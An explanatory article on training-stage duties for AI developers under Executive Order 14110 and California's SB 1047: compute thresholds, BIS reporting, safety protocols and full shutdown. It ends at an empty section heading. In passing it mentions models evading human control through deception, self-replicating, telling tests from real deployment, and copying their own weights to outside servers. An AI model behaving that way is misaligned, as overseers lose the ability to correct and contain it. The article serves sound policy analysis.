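# Duties on AI models during training under Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

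## How a model is trained, and when the law can apply to it

US Executive Order 14110 (2023) and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047, 2024) set out duties for AI developers that applied while a model was still in training. A company above certain size thresholds would have these duties before anyone outside the company used its model, even if it never released the model. The order was in force for just under fifteen months, and the bill never became law. Both raised the question of whether developers should have legal duties for a model that no outsider can use, and if so, which ones.

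President Joe Biden's order gave federal agencies many instructions, most of them unrelated to training. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their work toward "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about the industries that national defense depends on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, collected the reports. Section 4.2 required developers to supply information but did not forbid training runs or require approval for them.

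SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required more. Before training a "covered model", meaning one above set amounts of computation and cost, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and a working way to shut the model down. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from specified causes, and other harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the key to the debate was whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation used to develop a model or on the system's actual risks.

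The two histories overlapped:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning such models, a step it later described in the Federal Register (2024). The order had allowed 90 days, and the survey goes out on the 88th.
- 7 February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.
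- 28 and 29 August 2024: the California Assembly and then the Senate pass the bill.
- 9 September 2024: BIS announces, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a proposed rule that would turn the one-time survey into regular reporting.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office, through the order reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

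### The life of a large model

Both texts were aimed at neural networks, which are AI models made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves. The executive order counted a model as a dual-use foundation model only if it had at least tens of billions of these weights, which it called parameters. Weights matter to the law for two reasons. First, anyone who copies them has copied the model and needs only hardware and software to run it. Second, an inspector cannot tell what a model can do just by reading its weights, because researchers still understand the inner workings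 of models poorly.

Work on a model starts well before training. Developers collect, clean and filter the training data, and they can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that data selection greatly affects both what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Developers therefore make some of the choices that affect safety before training begins. They also need a computing cluster, a large group of specialized chips connected fast enough to work together on one task. Some companies own their clusters and others rent them from cloud providers. Assembling the resources to build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

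Next, in pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

Lawmakers measured the size of this effort in operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on whole numbers or floating-point numbers (the form in which computers store most fractions). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The basic step in a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add a third, so the total depends on whether that step counts as one operation or two. BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register counted it as two. The executive order and SB 1047 both set their main compute threshold, above which duties applied, at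 10^26 operations. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, the size at which the order required owners to report the cluster itself, would need a million seconds at full speed, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform that many operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

After pre-training, developers refine the base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights by training it on further data, such as a large collection of X-ray images for a model that will assist radiologists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad ones. The reward may come from human judgments, or from an automatic check when an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. According to the *International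 AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

The two measures treated further training of an existing model differently. BIS's proposed rule defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model. A separate category, "covered model derivative", included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies that had undergone lighter fine-tuning. Without this category, a developer's duties might have lapsed as soon as the developer altered the original model.

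Developers test a model between rounds of refinement. In red-team testing, a structured search for flaws, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model produce harmful output, behave in ways its makers did not foresee, or help with something it should refuse. Testers need a model to work on, so red-team results cannot exist before training. They can test a partly trained model, but further training may change the results. Even tests on a finished model have limits, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, performance in testing does not reliably predict risk in actual use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment.

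The developer can then use the model internally, meaning for anything other than training or testing that model, such as writing code or doing research. Internal use can begin well before the model is released, and can happen even if it never is. In 2025 an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medalist. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research and development, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes such use as "upstream" of public release, because a model that speeds up research helps determine which systems the public gets later, and when.

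A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and give customers access through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later withdraw access to a model whose weights it has kept, but it cannot recall published weights. Most developers continue fine-tuning after release, so the stages overlap and repeat, and a law that refers to the moment when training ends has to specify which moment.

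### Where a legal duty can begin

A law can impose a duty at any of these stages, and the choice of stage largely determines what a regulator will know when the duty is due.

Before training there is no model to examine, but a regulator can learn who plans the run, where the hardware is, roughly how much compute the developer intends to use, what security it has in place and how it plans to test. Under BIS's proposed rule, a company would give notice each quarter of runs planned for the following six months, so a notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of models, points out that American regulators already require registration of new drugs before clinical trials begin, and of pesticides before manufacture. These rules show that early registration is workable in general, though an AI developer has only a plan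 at that stage, while a drug company already has a compound it can analyze.

Companies nevertheless make decisions about safety at the start of pre-training. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how far its behavior matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. The delay was voluntary, but Amodei's essay also included pacing the frontier of AI among five principles for legislation.

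Once training is under way, a regulator can ask how much compute the run has used and what early tests have found. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, argues that legal requirements should start during training at the latest, because by then there is a model that could be stolen. *AI Model Registries* adds that developers could lose control of a model while testing it. The regulator does not have to depend on the developer alone, since a cloud provider that rents out a cluster can keep records of who uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses proposals to make providers verify their customers' identities, as banks must, and notes that monitoring individual queries to a finished model intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

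SB 1047 also had a trigger at first internal use. Before using a covered model for anything beyond training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. At this stage a regulator can get test results from a working model but little independent evidence, because nobody outside the company has used the model. This makes it important what the law requires developers to disclose. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the capabilities of internally used models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. A law with this trigger also has to define which internal uses count. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies the unclear boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" as one way working internal systems could escape obligations, and the two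 can be hard to tell apart at a company whose business is AI research.

Evidence about a model improves at release, because customers and independent researchers can try it for themselves. The danger may also grow. *AI Model Registries* observes that public deployment gives many more people the chance to attack a model or find uses its developers never anticipated. A duty that begins only at release comes too late to prevent a theft during training or an accident during internal use. But if duties apply only during development, they don't cover changes a developer makes afterward. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a firm that trains a model to behave safely to satisfy the rules, then reverses that training, which had probably reduced the model's performance, and deploys the harmful version.

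Last, a law can apply only after something has gone wrong. Courts can then award damages based on what happened. SB 1047 allowed the state attorney general to sue over violations. It also required developers to report a safety incident, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights, within 72 hours, even if no one had yet been harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem of deciding when to act an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

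## What the executive order made companies report

President Biden's order required companies to start reporting when they set out to build a large model. Section 4.2(a), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to supply the information "on an ongoing basis".

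The order did not explain what counted as demonstrating an intent. A company that had rented a cluster and fixed a start date had surely done so, but it is less clear whether a company had if its chief executive had only told an interviewer that a bigger model was coming. In its proposed rule, BIS later gave the phrase a practical meaning by requiring notice of plans for the next six months.

### Which models and clusters counted

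Under the order's definition, a dual-use foundation model had all of these features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means that it learned from the data without people labeling each example, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.
- It contained at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
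- It performed at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The third example bears most directly on unreleased models, because a model could deceive the staff supervising it before anyone else had access. Weapons advice does harm only when somebody acts on it, and most of the people who might do so are outside the company.

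A model with the dangerous capability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that made it refuse users' dangerous requests.

Nobody can check a model's capabilities before the model exists, so the order covered "potential" dual-use foundation models, and section 4.2(b) set thresholds that a company could calculate in advance. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then, interim conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23, a thousandth as many. A cluster of the size that the order required owners to report, running at its theoretical maximum,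 would perform 10^23 operations in less than 17 minutes.

A developer can estimate training compute before a run from the size of its cluster and the planned length of the run. The drafting was a little awkward, though, because the reporting duty extended to companies that only intended to develop a model, while the interim condition referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, no model meets that condition until most of its training is over. The more sensible reading is that planned compute counted too, and BIS wrote its later rule that way.

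The cluster duty applied more widely, to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, whether or not they trained models. Under the interim conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single datacenter, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Commerce could also have used these reports as a rough check on what developers told it. If a company had hardware big enough for a 10^26-operation training run but had declared no run, BIS would have had a reason to ask about it.

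### What the reports had to contain

Section 4.2(a) listed three subjects for developers.

Companies had to report any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such models. They also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the integrity of the training process against "sophisticated threats". These threats include tampering as well as theft, since an intruder who alters the training data or code could change how the finished model behaves.

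Companies had to report who owned and who possessed a model's weights, and how the company protected those weights. The owner and possessor can differ, for example when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines.

**Red-team results.** Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved a model's results. But the order gave NIST 270 days to write the guidance, until late July 2024, and the reporting duty was due to begin six months earlier. For the interval, the order named the test results it wanted:

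- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

These categories specified what companies had to report on but not how to test for it. Companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), an Associated Press story from the week the duty took effect. One company could therefore test whether its model could help with biological weapons by running a short list of questions, while another spent weeks on expert trials. Both could report that they had tested for this risk, but their results would have been hard to compare.

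### The survey of January 2024

Commerce carried out the order through its existing system of industry surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly surveys industries that matter to national defense, and companies that receive a survey must answer it, according to the bureau's general notice to respondents. Commerce had conducted more than 150 such surveys over 38 years, on subjects from textiles and footwear to semiconductors, according to Rozman-Kendler (2024), *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, testimony to a House subcommittee by the assistant secretary whose responsibilities included the surveys. The procedure was routine, but critics disputed whether the DPA allowed the government to use this power on AI developers.

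Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in late January. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* (2024), citing Wired, reported her as saying that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data. This overstated the duty, because the order's interim conditions excluded almost every language model at the time. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a summary of the same remarks by the law firm Akin, more accurately limited the duty to models trained with significant computing power. Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, and quoted Raimondo as saying that a company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag".

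BIS sent out the survey on 26 January 2024, but very little is publicly known about the answers. In May, Rozman-Kendler told the subcommittee that the survey asked developers how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure. It also covered providers of computing clusters. Commerce planned to use the data to help develop safety and security standards. The testimony listed the survey among work still in progress.

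By September the Bureau of Industry and Security was calling it a "pilot survey". The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) stated that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, stated that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training. The fact sheet named no companies, gave no findings, and did not mention what companies had reported about protecting their weights.

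Confidentiality rules are at least part of the reason no findings have been published. In an earlier survey of another industry, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised respondents that it would publish results only in aggregate. Even the fact that a company had taken part was exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records. The AI survey may therefore have produced findings that were never published, but outsiders can't tell how many companies answered, whether any refused, or whether any official acted on a test result. The public evidence shows that the government could collect this information, but not whether the information was useful.

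### The proposed rule of September 2024

A company has to answer a BIS survey only after BIS sends it one. The main change in the proposed rule, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), was that companies above the thresholds would have to report every quarter without waiting for BIS to find them. BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. It was still a proposal in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

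BIS justified the rule mostly by the needs of military suppliers. It argued that American defense manufacturers would have to build dual-use foundation models into their products to stay competitive, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models and whether it should stimulate more development. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, whether they could withstand cyberattacks, and whether adversaries could use them to make weapons. It presented safety as part of the quality and availability of products the military might buy.

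The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person". This meant American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as well as businesses. Such a person had to report if they conducted a qualifying training run or acquired, developed or came into possession of a qualifying cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The technical conditions differed somewhat from those in the order:

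| | Executive order, interim conditions | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
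| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No such condition |

Raising the minimum networking speed narrowed the cluster test by excluding clusters with links between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. Dropping the single-datacenter condition widened it, because machines in several buildings could then count as one cluster if the connections between them were fast enough.

BIS's broad definition of a training run covered both pre-training and fine-tuning, but it did not settle whether a company had to add together the compute used in each stage. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning on the same model. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above the order's interim threshold of 10^26, which applied to the computing power used to train the model. The proposed rule applied the threshold to a run, so the developer would have had to report only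 if the two stages counted as one run. BIS could have resolved this in a final rule, and the ambiguity would have mattered more as developers put more of their compute into later training.

The procedure had five steps:

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company emailed BIS a notice identifying any qualifying activities planned for the following six months.
2. BIS sent the company detailed questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
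3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, BIS told the company, which then had 14 days to resubmit it. BIS could repeat this step until the submission was complete.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days to reply and could ask for more time.
5. Once a company had no more qualifying activities, it had to affirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates. After seven affirmations in a row it could stop, until it had something new to report.

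The affirmations would have continued for almost two years. A company whose last notice was due on 15 April 2025 would have sent its final affirmation on 15 January 2027. Each affirmation would have been a short email, so the burden on companies with nothing to report would have been small. Without the affirmations, BIS could not have distinguished a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped reporting them.

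BIS's questions had to address the three subjects in the order, as well as "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or activities and risks that raised national security concerns. The rule's introduction attributed this fourth subject to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, which lists only three. The fourth subject would have let BIS ask about almost anything relevant to a model's safety.

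BIS acknowledged that the answers would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store them. It promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the DPA, which prohibits publication unless the president decides that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defense. The public would therefore have learned little more from the quarterly reports than from the survey.

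BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one person every quarter. The low end of the range is puzzling because the White House wrote the following month that companies had told Commerce about clusters capable of training powerful models. Perhaps those clusters didn't meet the technical conditions, or BIS kept the range wide to avoid revealing what respondents had told it.

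### How much warning the government would have had

Suppose the rule had been in force at the start of 2025, and a company had already decided to begin a training run above 10^26 operations on 1 September. The company would have had to report the run in its notice due on 15 April, which covered plans up to 15 October, so BIS would have learned of it about four and a half months ahead. If BIS had sent questions on 1 May, the company would have had to answer by 31 May. If BIS had told the company on 10 June that the answers were incomplete, a corrected version would have been due by 24 June. If BIS had asked for clarification on 1 July, the company would have had to reply by 8 July. BIS would then have had a full account of the company's security measures nearly eight weeks before training began.

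A run starting on 1 November 2025 fell outside the April notice. It would first have appeared in the notice due on 15 July, which covered plans up to 15 January 2026, and BIS would have had about three and a half months' warning. In general, a company that planned far enough ahead would have given between three and six months' notice. (The introduction to the rule counted the six months from the end of the quarter, while the regulation itself counted them from the notice. Both runs fall in the same notices either way.)

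A company that planned a training run late could have finished it without giving any warning. Suppose it decided on 1 May 2025 to start a run on 1 June, using a cluster that could pass 10^26 operations in five weeks. The company would already have sent its April notice, and the run would have ended in early July, before the next notice was due on 15 July. This is not very likely for pre-training, since companies usually have to arrange such large clusters long in advance, but it is more plausible for a large round of reinforcement learning on a model the company already has.

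A quarterly schedule is also slow when something unexpected happens during training. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, recommended in its comment on the rule that companies disclose unforeseen behavior by their systems within a week of discovering it. Under BIS's schedule, a company that discovered such behavior on 16 April might not have sent another notice until 15 July. BIS would then have had to send questions and wait up to 30 days for answers, which might have arrived in August. The institute also wanted red-team reports to include raw data, anomalous results and anonymized profiles of the testers. These details seem useful because a reassuring result means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried and whether they had the skills to succeed.

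BIS would still have learned most of what it knew about a model from the company that made it. It could have compared the company's declared training runs with the reports on its clusters, but those reports would not have shown whether the company had left out a dangerous test result. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended as its first measure a voluntary channel through which company employees and third parties could also report.

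### What companies remained free to do

Section 4.2 required companies to report safety test results but did not set a safety standard that their models had to meet. A company whose tests showed that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon had to report the result and describe any measures it had taken in response, but section 4.2 did not prevent it from continuing to train the model, using it internally or releasing it. However, when the reporting duty began, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar".

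Section 4.2 did not require companies to run the tests either. Until NIST issued its guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the listed dangers. A company that had never checked whether its model could replicate itself therefore had no result to report. This could have given companies a reason to test less, although they also had other reasons to test, including their customers and reputations.

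Companies also did not need permission to train. Under the proposed rule, a company could have sent its notice and started the training run on the planned date, even if BIS had not yet asked its questions or had found the answers alarming. BIS could have demanded a fuller answer within 14 days, but neither the order's reporting provisions nor the proposed rule gave it the power to stop or delay a run.

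## What SB 1047 required before and during training

California's bill went further than the federal order because it set conditions that a developer had to meet before it could lawfully start a large training run. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to have certain protections and a written plan in place, publish most of the plan and send a copy to the state attorney general. It could then start training the same day, without asking for permission or waiting for a reply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed in its June analysis of an earlier draft that the bill did not create a licensing regime, and this was still true of the version both houses passed in August.

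### Which models and harms counted

Until 2027, the bill defined a covered model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, with that computing power costing more than $100 million. The developer would have made its own reasonable assessment of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its chips would have used the same prices, whatever it had spent. Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024) raised a concern about transparency because developers would be evaluating their own models.

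At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so the two conditions coincide. If prices then fell by half, the same run would cost only $50 million, and a developer would have to use more than twice as many operations before its model counted. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), legislators added the cost condition because smaller companies would be able to pass a threshold based on operations alone as computing got cheaper. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not change the dollar amounts, which rose with inflation. The bill would have covered no known model when it passed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found none above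 10^26 operations even at the end of 2024.

Under the bill, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million, created a new covered model, and the bill described this fine-tuning as the new model's "initial training". The developer therefore apparently had to fulfill the duties that applied before training again before a large round of fine-tuning, even on its own model. But fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already a covered model, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total would be well above 10^26, but on their reading the result would not be a covered model. A court might have disagreed, because the main definition referred to the computing power used to train a model and did not mention pre-training. The bill also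 contained no instructions for a developer who planned a run below the threshold and then extended it past the threshold, when it was too late to do anything "before beginning".

Many of the duties also applied to covered model derivatives. If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, fine-tuning a copy with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations produced a derivative. Below that range, the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, and the copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This gap was deliberate, at least for people other than the original developer. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the $10 million floor as protection for people who adapt openly published models, since they would not be "developers" and would have no obligations. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The gap probably made little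 difference to the original developer, whose lightly fine-tuned model had still been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The bill's duties concerned the risk of "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
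- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if its conduct would have been a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence for a human
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties". Its definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model had not materially contributed. It also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Because storing was on this list, a developer could be responsible for a critical harm even if it had never released the model, for example if thieves copied the weights from its servers and used them in an attack.

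### Security and the written protocol

SB 1047 required developers to have reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before training, against unauthorized access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modifications. Executive Order 14110 had only required companies to describe their security. Under SB 1047, the protections had to be appropriate to the risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, who could combine cyberattacks with physical intrusion and deception. This definition fits a foreign intelligence service better than a lone hacker. The bill named no security standard, so each developer would have had to decide which protections were enough, and a court could later have disagreed.

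The longest of the duties was to write a safety and security protocol and put it into effect. It had to include:

- protections and procedures which, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care (the ordinary standard in negligence law) not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- requirements stated objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed them
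- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed such a risk, including after later modifications or if someone used the model to help create another one
- the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown
- the procedure for changing the protocol itself

The demand for objective detail would have excluded much of what companies tend to write about safety. A developer could not have met it by promising to test a model "thoroughly", but might have by promising that ten virologists would spend two weeks trying to get the model's help with a fixed set of tasks. Developers would not have had to specify every test before training, though. Calvin explains that because testing can be iterative, an August amendment required them to record specific tests before deployment instead.

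A developer had considerable freedom in writing the protocol but then had to implement it "as written". It had to make senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors complied, and for monitoring and reporting on compliance. The protocol also had to make compliance a condition of training the model, operating it, possessing it and giving outsiders access to it. The protocol was due before training, but it continued to bind the developer once training started. For example, a company that committed to testing a model every month during training and then skipped a month would have violated state law.

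The developer could have changed its protocol, however. The bill required it to review the protocol every year, taking into account the model's new capabilities and industry best practices, and allowed changes at other times under the protocol's own procedure. After a material change, the developer had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the attorney general. A developer that was behind schedule could have loosened its testing rules during a training run, and outsiders might not have found out for a month. It would still have had to take reasonable care, and a court could have considered the quality of the protocol when deciding whether it had.

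Developers could redact the published copy where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version, which was exempt from public records requests. Winston & Strawn thought developers might rely on the exception for confidential information so heavily that publication would achieve less than intended. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) worried instead that so much public reporting might have a chilling effect on some developers. The public would have learned more from these documents than from the confidential reports to BIS, but the protocol did not have to state when a run would start, where the hardware was or how much compute the developer planned to use.

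### What a full shutdown covered

A developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative under the developer's control. It included a half-trained model on the company's cluster, the copies its staff used, and the copies customers reached through its website. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a supporters' guide to the August text, explains that it did not include copies other people ran after the developer had published the weights. Stolen copies were also outside the developer's control. The bill did not define control, so some cases were less clear, such as a bank running a licensed model on its own servers under a contract that let the developer switch it off remotely.

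The exception for published weights was one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford University, argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. Brookings found some ambiguity in the June text that could explain this reading. The text applied the requirement to derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final amendments added the limit to covered models.

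The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not list events that would oblige them to do so. Each developer's own protocol mostly determined when it had to. If a company's protocol said it would shut down any model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server, the company would have been legally required to shut down a model that did so. A company that wrote much narrower conditions would have violated the bill only if a court found that it had not taken reasonable care. The bill also did not prescribe a technical method for shutting a model down.

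A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. For instance, if an electricity company used a model to balance its grid, switching the model off without warning might cause a blackout, so the developer might reasonably have warned the company or stopped other copies first. This risk would rarely have been a reason to hesitate during training, because no power station or hospital depends on a model that its developer is still training for the first time. The developer would lose time and money by stopping the run, but no one else's service would be interrupted.

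### What had to happen before the first real use

Further duties applied before a developer used a model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or to compliance with the law. They also applied before a release, if that came first. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
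- record its tests and their results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model

The word "exclusively" made this trigger broad. An engineer who asked a new model to fix the company's payroll software would have triggered it. A trial in which staff used the model for their ordinary work to test its performance probably would have too, because the work had its own purpose. Reasonable red-team testing would not have. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators introduced this wording in August. The earlier prohibition had applied to using a model "commercially or publicly", which might have excluded much of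 a company's internal use.

SB 1047 required an assessment before a model's first use, whether internal or public, so a company could not have let its staff work with a model for months and assessed it only when a public version was ready. Internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They may also let internal systems change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Tests of the public version, with its refusals and content filters, would reveal little about these risks.

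A developer could not use or release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition had the same exception for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Suppose a company found halfway through a training run that its model gave expert help with nerve agents. It could not have let its chemists use the model for product research, but the prohibition would not have stopped it from finishing the run. This makes some sense because further training might remove the dangerous capability, and the company would need to test whether it had. But the bill also imposed a general duty, starting before training, to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. The attorney general could have argued that a company breached this duty if it discovered the problem and continued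 without changing anything.

The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days of the first use that triggered these duties, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to give the outcome of the assessment and describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause. It also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms, and explain how the officer had verified the company's compliance. If a company finished training on 1 May 2026 and its engineers first used the model for their work on 10 May, the statement was due by 9 June. The company could therefore have used the model for up to a month before the state received its first account of what the model could do.

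### Audits, incidents and other sources of information

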